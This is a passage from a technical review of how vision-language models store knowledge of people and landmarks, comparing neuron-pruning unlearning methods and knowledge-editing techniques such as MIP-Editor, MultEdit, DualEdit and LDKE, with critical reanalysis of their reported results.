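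In Wang and colleagues' LLaVA run, scores for the targets fell by similar amounts on image and text questions, but text scores fell slightly more for other people than for the targets. In Li and colleagues' run, MANU hardly changed LLaVA. Qwen2-VL's scores fell about as much for other people as for the targets. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scores for the targets fell 18.8 points on text questions and only 3.2 on image questions, so the even erasure across images and text that Liu and colleagues reported doesn't hold for every model.

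*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* reports that on UMU-Bench, MANU lowered LLaVA's scores on questions about the target people by 26 points for both image and text questions. Scores on questions about other people also fell, by 22.5 points for image questions and 9.5 for text questions, so an equal drop on both question types for the targets doesn't imply that the unlearning is selective.

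These reruns may not reproduce MANU faithfully. Liu and colleagues describe MANU as pruning without gradient updates, but the UMU-Bench settings for it list four epochs of training and a learning rate. Any added training could change how much the model forgets.

### MIP-Editor

Li and colleagues developed MIP-Editor as an alternative to MANU. They argue that scoring neurons one at a time misses how information passes between layers, and that removing the neurons chosen this way damages knowledge the model should keep. They instead look for a path, a series of neurons in successive layers that together influence the answer. MIP-Editor finds one path in the language backbone using text questions and another in the vision encoder using image questions.

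To score a path in the backbone, MIP-Editor scales the activations of its neurons from zero up to their normal values in *m* equal steps. At each step, it measures the slope of the correct answer's probability with respect to each neuron's activation. The path's score is

*S* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> *g*<sub>lk</sub>

Here *a*<sub>j</sub> is the normal activation of neuron *j*, and *g*<sub>lk</sub> is the slope for neuron *l* at step *k*. In the vision encoder, MIP-Editor uses the squared slope of the answer's log probability instead. Squaring removes the sign, so the score cannot distinguish neurons that support the answer from neurons that suppress it.

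There are too many possible paths to score them all, so MIP-Editor works through the layers in order, starting with the first. In each layer, it keeps the neurons it has already chosen and adds the one that gives the highest score.

The slopes tie the score to the answer, which MANU's activation differences do not, but the printed formula has a flaw. It multiplies the sum of all the activations by the sum of all the slopes, so a neuron with no effect on the answer can still raise the score. Suppose the path so far has activations totalling 2 and slopes totalling 0.2, for a score of 0.4, and that adding a neuron leaves the existing slopes unchanged. Adding a neuron with an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.1 raises the score to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Adding one with an activation of 3 and a slope of 0 raises it to 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, so the search would choose this neuron even though it has no effect on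 the answer.

After finding the paths, MIP-Editor sets the selected neurons' activations to zero, as in ordinary pruning, and then retrains only those neurons. The training pushes the model's internal vector at a chosen layer towards a random direction for questions about the targets, and keeps it close to the original model's for questions about other people. Li and colleagues intend the retraining to recover the general knowledge that zeroing removes without restoring what the model should forget.

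Accuracy on MLLMU-Bench with a 5% forget set was:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets, image | 39.2% → 4.8% | 56.8% → 38.4% |
| Targets, text | 49.6% → 9.6% | 50.4% → 36.8% |
| Others, image | 37.7% → 58.2% | 51.6% → 47.2% |
| Others, text | 47.2% → 36.8% | 52.6% → 47.3% |

Li and colleagues' headline forgetting rates, about 88% for images and 81% for text, come from Qwen, the smaller model. The equivalent rates for LLaVA are 32% and 27%. Qwen's low scores also call for some caution because they are far below the 25% expected from guessing. With a score of 4.8%, Qwen may be avoiding correct answers based on information it still stores, or failing to choose any of the options. The 20-point gain on images of other people probably comes from the retraining, which includes those people, so it is not evidence that the editing preserved existing knowledge.

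Editing only the visual path left Qwen's accuracy on text questions about the targets at 49.6%, as expected if that path lies entirely in the vision encoder. Editing only the textual path reduced it to 41.6%. Editing both reduced it to under 10%, which is puzzling because the visual path should have no influence on text questions. This may be because the combined version also trained the backbone's neurons on image questions, which would make the retraining more important than the choice of path.

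### Local neurons or a shared subspace

*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting*, by most of the same researchers as Wang and colleagues, proposes that visual knowledge occupies a shared subspace rather than a small set of neurons. This subspace is a set of directions in the model's vectors that spans many layers and neurons. Recognising Clara would then depend on a pattern across many neurons, each of which also helps recognise other people. Zeroing those neurons would weaken recognition of everyone and could disrupt the connection between images and text.

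Its main evidence is the damage that MANU did to LLaVA-1.5-7B on CLEAR, the benchmark of invented authors:

| Question type | Before | After MANU |
|---|---|---|
| Target authors, image | 63.3% | 39.8% |
| Other authors, image | 54.0% | 25.8% |
| Real-world questions, image | 53.7% | 49.8% |
| Real-world questions, text | 85.4% | 68.3% |

MANU reduced accuracy by 28.2 points on images of the authors it should have preserved, more than the 23.5 points on the targets, as one would expect if the same neurons help recognise both groups. Wang and colleagues had published identical figures in 2025, so both sets appear to come from a single measurement.

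But the other results fit this explanation less well. If pruning had broken the general connection between images and text, accuracy on real-world image questions should have dropped sharply, but it fell only 3.9 points, compared with 17.1 on real-world text questions. The same method lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on images of other authors by only 5.7 points. Two fine-tuning methods that prune nothing also reduced LLaVA's accuracy on those images, from 54.0% to about 38%, so some of the damage may be specific to LLaVA and this benchmark.

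Li and colleagues' run of MANU on the same model and benchmark contradicts the result more directly. Accuracy on images of other authors barely fell, from 43.5% to 42.3%. But accuracy on the targets also fell by only about 1 point, so MANU caused little forgetting of either the targets or the other authors in their experiment. Their model had also learned CLEAR less well before MANU was applied, scoring 44.7% on the targets compared with 63.3% in the other experiment. They warn that small changes to the learning rate or batch size often make models collapse on CLEAR, and they treat their results on it as supplementary.

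*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting* retrains only the vision module and restricts the changes to directions that the retained images hardly use. The paper also compares this method with a version restricted to randomly chosen directions. On MLLMU-Bench, the paper's method gave higher accuracy than the random version on images of other people (45.0% against 43.6%) and, as intended, lower accuracy on the targets (29.6% against 32.4%). The choice of directions therefore has some effect, but this experiment doesn't test whether individual neurons hold visual knowledge.

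Li and colleagues' test of MIP-Editor is more relevant, although they ran it for another purpose. When they zeroed the path neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but skipped the step that misdirects the model's vectors, accuracy on images of the targets rose from 39.2% to 43.6%. If the model had stored its visual knowledge of the targets only in those neurons, accuracy should have fallen. Either the search found the wrong neurons, or other neurons could serve the same function.

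In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Li and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and zeroed the rest. Answers began to improve when they kept more than about 32 neurons per layer and were best at around 512. When they chose neurons with a score like MANU's, they had to keep about 8,192 per layer to get close to that performance. The path search seems better at finding neurons that matter to the model's performance. But they measured this on both the forget and retain sets, so the result shows that the neurons are generally important, not that they hold knowledge about particular people.

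The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues themselves used neuron pruning as the first step of their 2025 method, and reported better results from combining it with selective fine-tuning than from using either alone. Knowledge spread across hundreds of neurons could still be partly separable if some of those neurons contributed much more to knowledge about one person than about others.

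### What activation differences can show

A neuron that activates differently for a picture than for a name is receiving different input in the two cases. This difference doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the answer, which depends on its outgoing weights. For example, a neuron might activate strongly for every bearded man without affecting which profession the model gives.

Besides identifying the person differently, image questions contain hundreds of visual tokens that text questions lack. MANU's formulas use one activation per neuron for each question, although a neuron has a separate activation at every token. If that value is an average over all the tokens, the visual tokens will largely determine it for image questions. The comparison with other people should cancel many of these differences, but a neuron's activity still would not be evidence that it stores the knowledge.

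Liu and colleagues support their claim that images and text activate distinct neurons with heatmaps of how much knowledge remains in each layer after erasure. Images and text could leave different amounts of knowledge in a layer even if they activated the same neurons to different degrees, so comparing layers can't establish the claim.

Disabling neurons is a better test because it shows whether the answer depends on them. To show that the neurons matter for a particular fact, researchers would also need to disable the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. If random pruning hurt performance by a similar amount, the loss would reflect general damage. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a control, although the attention-head experiments by Ortu and colleagues included one.

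The closest equivalent is a version of MIP-Editor that selected neurons using a simple score based on activation differences instead of the path search, but was otherwise unchanged. Accuracy fell to about 2% on both image and text questions, for the targets and for everyone else. The choice of neurons clearly affects how much other knowledge survives, but without a random set for comparison, we can't tell whether the neurons from the path search were especially good or those from the simpler score were especially bad.

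## Editing experiments that test a changed fact with images and with text

Disabling neurons usually damages other answers as well as the target. Knowledge editing can test more precisely whether pictures and names lead to the same stored fact, because a researcher can change one fact using a picture and then ask about it by name, or the reverse.

### Reliability, generality and locality

Suppose a researcher shows LLaVA a photograph of the Space Needle, asks "Which city is this building in?" and edits the model to answer "Portland" instead of "Seattle". Reliability is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer to that exact question. Generality is how often, as a percentage, it gives the new answer when the researcher rewords the question or uses another photograph of the same building. Locality is the percentage of answers to unrelated questions that the edit leaves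 unchanged. Researchers often report locality separately for text questions (text locality) and image questions (image locality).

Most of the experiments below measure locality against the original model's answers, so an edited model has to keep its old mistakes as well as its correct answers to score well. Text locality tests use unrelated questions, so a high score doesn't show what the model answers when a user names the subject of the edit, such as the Space Needle.

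### Three edits that can produce the same answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, split a fact learned from a picture into two parts. One part links the image to an entity, as in "this is the Space Needle". The other is a textual fact about that entity, as in "the Space Needle is in Seattle". Together they give the combined answer, "the building in this picture is in Seattle". Their benchmark has a separate type of edit for each part and for the combination, and the three should have different effects on image and text questions:

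| Edit | "Which city is this building in?" (same photograph) | "Which city is the Space Needle in?" |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is in the picture: Space Needle → Eiffel Tower | Paris | Seattle |
| The fact about the named entity: Seattle → Portland | Portland | Portland |
| The combined answer: Seattle → Portland | Portland | Portland, if the developer meant to change the fact |

The third edit is ambiguous because "Portland" would also be correct if the developer meant that the photograph shows a different building that really is in Portland. Zhang and colleagues therefore attach an explanation to each combined edit to indicate that the textual fact has changed.

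They add a fourth measure, consistency, which tests whether the model's other answers follow from the edit. After changing who is in the picture, they use the picture to ask for a fact about the new entity. After changing the textual fact, they ask the image question, and after changing the combined answer, they ask the text question.

### MultEdit: rewriting one early matrix

MultEdit, the editor that Basu and colleagues based on their causal traces, changes the combined answer. It rewrites the second matrix of a single early MLP block, and it does so in three steps. First, it runs the model on the picture and question and saves the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of the referring words, such as "building" in "this building". This vector is the key, *k*. Next, it adjusts the matrix's output at that token by gradient descent, leaving all weights unchanged, until the model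 gives the new answer a high probability. The adjusted output is *z*. Finally, it looks for a new matrix *W* that turns *k* into *z* but stays close to the original matrix, *W*<sub>0</sub>. It minimises

‖*W k* − *z*‖² + λ ‖*W* − *W*<sub>0</sub>‖²

The first term measures how far the edit is from its goal, and the second how much the matrix has changed. The number λ sets the balance between them, and Basu and colleagues used 0.01. The problem has an exact solution, so this last step needs no further training:

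*W* = (λ *W*<sub>0</sub> + *z k*<sup>T</sup>) (λ *I* + *k k*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *k*<sup>T</sup> is *k* written as a row. Rearranging the solution makes the effect of the edit easier to see:

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (*z* − *W*<sub>0</sub> *k*) *k*<sup>T</sup> / (λ + *k*<sup>T</sup>*k*)

The edit adds the same correction, *z* − *W*<sub>0</sub>*k*, to the matrix's output for every input, scaled by how closely the input resembles *k*. If *k* has length 1, the edited question gets 99% of the correction. Another input of the same length gets 89% if its cosine similarity to *k* is 0.9, and 10% if it is 0.1.

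Basu and colleagues used MultEdit to edit LLaVA-7B on about 450 image questions that the model had answered wrongly. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 for reworded questions. When they inserted facts about obscure landmarks, the probability was 0.83 for the original questions and 0.79 for reworded ones. Accuracy on unrelated image questions fell by about 1.5 points in both experiments. MultEdit did better than fine-tuning on every measure.

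None of these tests includes a question that names the subject of the edited fact, which is the most important case here, and none measures text locality. The formula also suggests that an edit that moved the Space Needle to Portland might move other buildings there too. Basu and colleagues edited layer 2, where the vector at "building" may still largely reflect the word itself, so photographs of two different buildings could produce similar keys. The unrelated questions came from a general-knowledge set and a set about film directors, so they would mostly miss such errors.

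### VisEdit: changing the image vectors inside the backbone

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, looked for the layers and image regions that an answer depends on, then used the results to build an editor called VisEdit. They first applied the logit lens to the output of every attention and MLP block at the last token. A block scored highly if its output gave the answer both a high probability and a large logit compared with the other blocks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the deeper layers contributed more than the shallow ones.

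To find the important image regions, they added noise to one visual token at a time and recalculated the next attention block's output at the last token. The visual token's contribution was

*C* = ½ (1 − cos(*a*, *a*′))

where *a* is the attention output without noise and *a*′ is the output with it. A value of 0 means that the direction of the output didn't change, and 1 means that it reversed. In the deeper layers, the high values clustered on the objects mentioned in the question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first gathers the meaning of the question at the last token, then extracts the relevant visual information in later layers. This agrees with the causal traces that found important attention effects at the last token in the middle layers, although a large change in one attention output doesn't have to change the answer.

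VisEdit leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small trained module, or adapter, before the layers with high contributions. The adapter receives the backbone's vectors for the edit example, including its new answer. When the user asks another image question, the adapter mixes information from the example into the visual tokens. A second component, the influence mapper, sets how much each visual token changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, Chen and colleagues changed the answer for a photograph of a skateboarder from "skateboarding" to "football". The edited LLaVA still focused on the region around the skateboard but answered "football".

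VisEdit scored 94.1% on image locality with LLaVA, and 83.8% without the influence mapper. Its text locality was guaranteed to be 100% in both cases, because a text question contains no visual tokens for the adapter to change. For the same reason, VisEdit can never change the model's answer to a text-only question. If a developer used it to teach the model that the Space Needle is in Portland, the model would still answer "Seattle" when asked about the Space Needle by name without an image. VisEdit is therefore better suited to changing whom the model identifies in a picture than to changing a fact.

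### DualEdit: separate layers for words and images

VisEdit changes only the visual tokens. In *DualEdit*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an editor should also change the text tokens, and at which layers. Using 1,000 examples with LLaVA-1.5-7B, they measured how much attention each kind of token received and how much the output changed when they added noise to its vectors. Text tokens received more attention on average, and only a few visual tokens received much. Attention to text tokens and to visual tokens peaked at different shallow layers, and the effect of the noise also varied across layers differently for each kind.

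The difference in average attention is less informative than it looks. Attention weights add up to 1, and LLaVA has 576 visual tokens, so the average visual token would get little attention even if the model relied heavily on the image. The different peaks show where the model is sensitive to changes in each type of vector, but not where it stores visual or textual knowledge.

Shi and colleagues then trained adapters for one type of token at a time and tried them at layers 16 to 19:

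| Adapter changes | Reliability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 97.7–97.8% | 85.3–92.4% | 71.3–80.1% |
| Visual tokens | 95.8–96.1% | 100% | 75.6–78.0% |

(The paper discusses these results alongside its LLaVA analysis, but the same figures reappear in its results for BLIP2-OPT, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is probably where they come from.)

Changing the text tokens made the edits slightly more reliable but altered some unrelated text answers. Both adapters altered more than a fifth of the unrelated image answers in most layers. The full DualEdit method uses two adapters, one for text tokens at layer 16 and one for visual tokens at layer 19, and adds a gate to protect answers unrelated to the edit. The gate compares the vector at the last token of the user's question with the corresponding vector from the edit example. If their cosine similarity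 is above a threshold, the adapters switch on. Otherwise the original model answers.

In BLIP2, adding the gate raised text locality from 90.5% to 100% and image locality from 72.0% to 99.9%, while reliability stayed at 98.3%. DualEdit's near-perfect locality therefore comes from the gate rather than the choice of layers, and the adapters themselves are no more selective with the gate than without it.

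Shi and colleagues also compared DualEdit with VisEdit and several older editors on LLaVA-1.5-7B. MEND trains a small network to turn the gradient from one example into a weight change. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. SERAC stores edits separately and sends questions that match an edit to a second model.

| Editor | Reliability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
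| Fine-tuning, vision encoder | 31.7% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, last backbone layer | 31.8% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| IKE | 91.4% | 60.2% | 51.1% |
| SERAC | 82.5% | 100% | 57.5% |
| MEND | 92.3% | 90.3% | 81.1% |
| VisEdit | 95.8% | 100% | 91.1% |
| DualEdit | 96.9% | 100% | 99.6% |

Fine-tuning preserved other answers here mainly because it rarely changed the target answer. The benchmark, E-VQA, consists of general visual questions, like the one about the skateboarder. It can show that an editor changes the model's answers about an image, but it provides little evidence about stored facts.

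### LDKE: choosing layers for each fact

DualEdit uses the same two layers for every edit. LDKE, by Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, selects layers separately for each one. Causal tracing would take about 571 seconds per example, so Gu and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only one run of the model. At the last token, they apply the logit lens before and after each MLP block and calculate

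*c* = log *P*<sub>after</sub> − log *P*<sub>before</sub>

where *P* is the probability of the new answer. They consider only the second half of the layers and edit those with the highest scores, using a network like MEND to generate the weight changes.

The score *c* measures how much each block raises the probability of the new answer, "Portland", not where the model stores the original fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The logarithm also favours large relative changes, however small the probabilities. A block that raises "Portland" from 0.1% to 0.4% scores 1.39, while one that raises it from 20% to 30% scores 0.41. The method may find layers where it is easy to push the model towards the new answer, which is useful for editing but different from finding a stored fact.

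LDKE also has a gate, and its design exposes a weakness in DualEdit's gate. In BLIP2, Gu and colleagues compared the last-token vector of the edit example with those of other questions. The average similarity was only 0.17 for unrelated text questions, so a gate can easily exclude them. But it was 0.68 for unrelated questions about the same picture, close to the 0.75 for questions whose answers should change, so a gate based on the raw vectors would have difficulty separating these two groups. For example, if the edit moves the Space Needle to Portland, "Which state is this building in?" should get a new answer, but "What colour is the sky?" should not.

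Gu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of question, which reduced the similarity for unrelated questions about the same picture to 0.30. The original weights answer any question that scores below 0.5. The improvement varied greatly by model:

| Model | Text locality | Image locality, general | Image locality, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 100% | not reported | 86.2% |
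| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 99.1% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 99.8% | 23.5% |

The general image scores come from VLKEB, a benchmark about entities in pictures, and the same-picture scores come from FGVEdit, which has several questions per image. Judged on VLKEB alone, editing InternVL3.5 would look almost perfectly selective, but on FGVEdit it changed about three-quarters of the unrelated answers about the edited picture. The same-picture test is more relevant to visual erasure, which must leave other answers about the picture intact, such as the colour of Clara Schaefer's jacket.

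LDKE also works poorly for successive edits, and its reliability fell close to zero after only 10. Gu and colleagues think this happens because they trained the weight-changing network on the original model, so it becomes less accurate as that model's weights change.

### Whether localisation finds better layers to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact in a text-only model helps to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing results hardly predicted which layers were best to edit.

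This is less surprising given that editors such as MultEdit search for whatever output makes the model produce "Portland". Because the blocks' outputs add up, an editor can override a fact at one layer even if another layer supplied it, as long as the edit happens where it can still influence the answer.

Basu and colleagues found a similar but weaker result in LLaVA. Edits to the early layers identified by their traces worked best, but edits to middle and later layers also had some success, which they note resembles Hase and colleagues' result. Their experiment compares broad groups of layers, whereas a closer replication would check, for each fact, whether a stronger trace at a layer predicts a better edit there. The advantage of early layers also fits the idea that MultEdit changes what "this building" refers to, since an early edit leaves more layers to act on the new reference.

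Chen and colleagues compared VisEdit's chosen layer in BLIP2 with six others:

| Layer | Reliability | Image locality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 96.4% | 85.8% |
| 15 | 97.7% | 92.2% |
| 19 (chosen by attribution) | 98.8% | 92.3% |
| 25 | 97.5% | 88.6% |
| 30 | 86.2% | 86.0% |

The attribution analysis selected the best of the seven layers. But layer 15 was only 1.1 points less reliable, with almost identical image locality, and even layer 0 reached 95% reliability. Layer 30 did worst, although deep layers contribute most to the answer according to the attribution analysis. Chen and colleagues suggest that an edit so late in the model has too little room to affect the output, so a large contribution alone doesn't make a layer a good place to edit.

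DualEdit shows the same broad pattern. Shi and colleagues found that, without the gate, adapters at layers 16 and 19 of BLIP2 averaged 91.4% over all the measures, compared with 88.6% when both were at layer 10, 76.5% at layer 5 and 61.0% at layer 30. Moving an adapter by a layer or two made little difference. In their table of single adapters, layer 17 was slightly more reliable than the chosen layer for both text and visual tokens. The choice of layers was based more on trial and error than on localisation, because they settled on the layers by testing how well the adapters worked, and the attention peaks were at shallower layers.

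Gu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, keeping LDKE's weight-changing network and varying only how they chose the layers:

| Layers edited | Reliability | Related questions | Unrelated questions, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8% | 70.9% | 19.8% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.2% | 75.0% | 17.4% |
| Chosen by LDKE's shortcut | 96.0% | 76.3% | 19.7% |

The paper labels these as Gemma 3 results, but the first row exactly matches its InternVL3.5 figures for MEND, so they probably describe InternVL3.5. Localisation raised accuracy on related questions by 4 to 5 points but did not protect unrelated ones. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, because very late layers did badly in the other two experiments. LDKE searches the whole second half of the model, so a fixed set of layers from the middle of that range would have been a fairer comparison.

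Localisation helps an editor avoid the worst layers and may add a few points over a fixed choice of layer. The layers it picks are only slightly better than neighbouring ones, and none of these experiments shows that localisation makes an edit more selective.

### Consistency across pictures and names

The editing methods above change answers to image questions, but they weren't tested on text questions that name the entity. Zhang and colleagues' consistency scores cover such questions, though only for older editing methods. They tested InstructBLIP, with a Vicuna-7B backbone, and MiniGPT-v2, with Llama-2-Chat-7B. A question entered the test set only if both models recognised the entity, knew the fact when given its name and answered correctly from its picture, so an inconsistent answer after the edit is unlikely to mean that the model never knew the fact.

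The test set has 920 edits to who is in the picture and 982 of each of the other types. The table gives consistency for InstructBLIP, with locality in brackets:

| Editor | Who is in the picture | Textual fact | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, projector | 38.1% (0.3%) | 87.6% (4.2%) | 76.4% (2.8%) |
| Fine-tuning, last backbone layer | 9.1% (0.0%) | 90.4% (4.0%) | 86.5% (4.9%) |
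| MEND, projector | 18.4% (93.2%) | 3.9% (95.0%) | 5.5% (85.9%) |
| MEND, backbone | 9.5% (53.2%) | 55.9% (79.3%) | 50.5% (64.8%) |
| SERAC | 9.1% (87.7%) | 90.4% (89.5%) | 86.5% (99.1%) |
| IKE | 49.1% (not tested) | 73.7% (94.2%) | 48.2% (not tested) |

Fine-tuning the backbone reached 90.4% consistency when facts were edited in text and tested with images, but its locality was only 4.0%, so the edit also changed nearly every unrelated answer. The high consistency is therefore weak evidence of transfer, since a model that replied "Portland" to everything would get a perfect score. In the first column, the correct answer differs from the one used in the edit, so repeating the edited answer doesn't work. After learning to call the Space Needle the Eiffel Tower, the model has to answer "Paris", and consistency falls to 9.1%.

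SERAC combines high consistency with high locality. Its second model is the same fine-tuned backbone, which explains why the two editors have identical consistency scores. SERAC achieves its high locality by keeping most unrelated questions from reaching that model. As with DualEdit's gate, this doesn't show that the underlying edit was selective.

MEND's edits to the backbone are better evidence of a shared store. When MEND changed a textual fact, 66.5% of the edits succeeded on the text question and 55.9% on the matching image question, while 79.3% of unrelated answers stayed the same. When it changed the combined answer, 70.6% succeeded on the image question and 50.5% on the text question. New facts therefore carried over from text to images and from images to text more often than general damage would explain.

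Another possible explanation is that the edit taught the model to answer "Portland" to any question about which city a building is in. Such an edit would score well on both locality and consistency, because the unrelated questions always asked about a different relation as well as a different subject. To rule this out, the researchers would need to ask where some other building is. The result also comes from only one model. In MiniGPT-v2, only 2.9% of MEND's textual edits succeeded, so there was almost nothing to transfer.

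Fine-tuning the projector changed 91.8% of the textual facts in InstructBLIP, which was possible only because Zhang and colleagues supplied a black image with every text question. They found that black, white and random-noise images made little difference to InstructBLIP's accuracy before editing, but the black image can still act as a signal for the new answer once the projector is edited. In MiniGPT-v2, the same edit reached 98.8% reliability but only 31.7% consistency, perhaps because a real photograph doesn't provide that signal.

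Editing the projector gave more consistent results than editing the backbone when the edit changed who is in the picture. With MEND in InstructBLIP, consistency was 18.4% for projector edits and 9.5% for backbone edits, although the projector edits succeeded only 32.4% of the time and the backbone edits 88.6%. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that an editor should change the component that corresponds to the type of knowledge being edited. IKE did best on these identity changes, with consistency of 49.1% in InstructBLIP and 60.6% in MiniGPT-v2. IKE puts the new identity into the prompt as text, so the model can recall facts from a name, which is generally easier for vision-language models than recalling them from an image.

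Two later works report further failures of transfer. On the UniKE benchmark (2026), which covers 2,971 subjects, edits made in text seldom carry over to the images a model generates. (A separate editing method, published in 2024, is also called UniKE.) *Transient Blindness* (2025) describes edited models that ignore the picture. Such a model could give the new answer in response to the wording alone, which would inflate its reliability and generality scores.

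### A new name for the old entity

MC-MKE shows that edits to who is in a picture often fail to carry over to related facts. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model answers questions after such an edit. In its example, the developer changes the name a model gives for a photograph of Joe Biden to "Donald Trump", then asks three questions. The first, "What is the full name of Biden?", has no image and should still produce Biden's name. The second, "Which university did the person in this image graduate from?", tests whether the model still gives facts about Biden when shown the photograph. The third uses the photograph to ask for a fact about Trump.

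The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5. A successful edit should score high in the first and last columns and low in the middle two.

| Editor | New name from picture | New name when asked about the old entity in text | Old entity's facts from picture | New entity's facts from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 26.1% | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, backbone | 99.4% | 99.1% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
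| MEND | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 38.8% |
| SERAC | 99.6% | 75.4% | 92.2% | 48.1% |
| IKE | 100% | 66.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuning, vision module | 99.9% | 26.1% | 51.2% | 54.6% |

The unedited model already scores 26% to 40% in columns where it should score close to zero. The scoring probably gives credit for partial matches, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute scores.

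MEND's edits score well on the usual measures. The model gives the new name for the photograph 99.0% of the time, with text locality of 81.4% and image locality of 86.8%. But it also gives the new name when the text question mentions Biden, and it still answers factual questions about the photograph as if it showed Biden. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edit kept the link between the image and Biden and added a false link between the two names.

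An edit made with a picture changed the model's answers to text questions, so questions with pictures and questions in text seem to share at least some of the components that produce a name. But the model still gave the old facts when shown the picture, so it must be able to reach those facts without going through the name it would give. Similar wording could explain part of the confusion, since both the edit and the text test ask for a full name. Asking for a third politician's full name would help to measure that effect. Wording probably isn't the whole explanation for MEND, since the model edited with that method kept most of its answers about visually similar entities.

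Fine-tuning the vision module necessarily avoided this confusion entirely, because the question included no image. The edit also weakened the photograph's link to the old facts, from 92.2% to 51.2% in LLaVA and from 72.6% to 35.0% in Qwen-VL, though only from 73.0% to 65.5% in MiniGPT-4. But it damaged recognition of other people and things. Image locality, which Wu and colleagues measured on visually similar entities, was 18.8% in LLaVA, 19.8% in MiniGPT-4 and 4.0% in Qwen-VL. They also tried restricting other editors to the stage where the model links an image to an entity, and report that this substantially reduced the confusion between names.

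An erasure could fail in the same way as these edits. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "I don't know" when given Clara Schaefer's portrait and the question "Who is this?" The model might then stop naming her but still reveal from the portrait that she is a software engineer who lives in Munich. It might also answer "I don't know" when asked in text who Clara Schaefer is. A test that asked only for her name from the portrait would count the erasure as a success.

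## Erasure experiments that select weights across the whole model

Erasing Clara Schaefer's face from a model has to stop every answer that depends on recognising her, whereas an edit changes only one answer, so unlearning methods usually fine-tune the model on a set of questions about the target. The simplest methods let this training change any weight. More selective methods first choose which weights the training may change, in effect guessing where the model stores the knowledge.

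### Four plain methods

Liu and colleagues tested four methods from text-only unlearning on MLLMU-Bench. All four lower the probability of the correct answers in the forget set. In the formulas, *L*<sub>f</sub> and *L*<sub>r</sub> are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and a higher loss means a lower probability of the correct answers.

- Gradient ascent minimises −*L*<sub>f</sub>. Nothing in the formula protects other knowledge.
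- Gradient difference minimises −*L*<sub>f</sub> + *L*<sub>r</sub>, so it also trains the model to keep answering the retain set correctly.
- KL minimisation replaces *L*<sub>r</sub> with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities on the retain set have moved from the original model's.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises (2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>β</sup>), averaged over the forget set. Here *p* is the model's probability for the answer, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from a reference model trained only on the retain set.

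NPO's push on log *p* weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.4, the value Huo and colleagues used, the push is only 27% as strong when *p* is 1% of *p*<sub>ref</sub> as when the two are equal. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which helps explain why it so often wrecks a model.

Liu and colleagues also compared gradient ascent on image questions with gradient ascent on text alone, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training with images lowered multiple-choice accuracy on image questions more than text-only training did. On free answers and missing-word questions, however, text-only training did more damage to answers about the targeted people, whether or not the question included a picture. This could mean that image answers draw on the same facts as text answers. But text-only training also hurt free answers about other people more, so it may simply have made the model worse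 at writing.

### Single Image Unlearning

*Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to erase visual recognition from a vision-language model. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA for six steps using one picture of Donald Trump and four kinds of training example. The first kind gives the man in the picture a wrong name, such as "Jacob Campbell", because the model tended to give vague or wrong names for people it had never seen. With these examples alone, the model recognised Trump under both names, so they added a second kind that gives him an invented appearance. The model then lost its textual knowledge of Trump as well, so they added a third kind that states a true fact about him and a fourth about other subjects.

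Textual knowledge didn't survive by itself in this experiment. Li and colleagues had to train the model to keep it.

They also found a conflict in methods that combine gradient ascent with a KL term. Ascent lowers the probability of "Donald Trump", while the KL term pulls the model back towards its original predictions, in which that name is likely. Their own KL term leaves out the tokens of Trump's name and skips the positions where the training sentence contains the new name.

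On unseen pictures of Trump, Single Image Unlearning scored 99.0% for forgetting with LLaVA-7B and 90.0% with LLaVA-13B, while gradient ascent scored 36.3% and 24.7%. The 7B model averaged 60.7 on general visual benchmarks after Single Image Unlearning and 9.0 after gradient ascent, which left it producing mostly blanks and repeated words. The main comparison has no score for text questions about Trump, so it doesn't measure how much textual knowledge the method preserved.

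One example suggests that some of it survived. Shown a photograph of the Trump family, the altered model misidentified Donald and Melania Trump. When Li and colleagues cropped the photograph to show only Melania, the model named her and stated her relationship to Donald. They suggest that the model had partly relied on recognising Donald to recognise Melania.

### How MMUnlearner chooses weights

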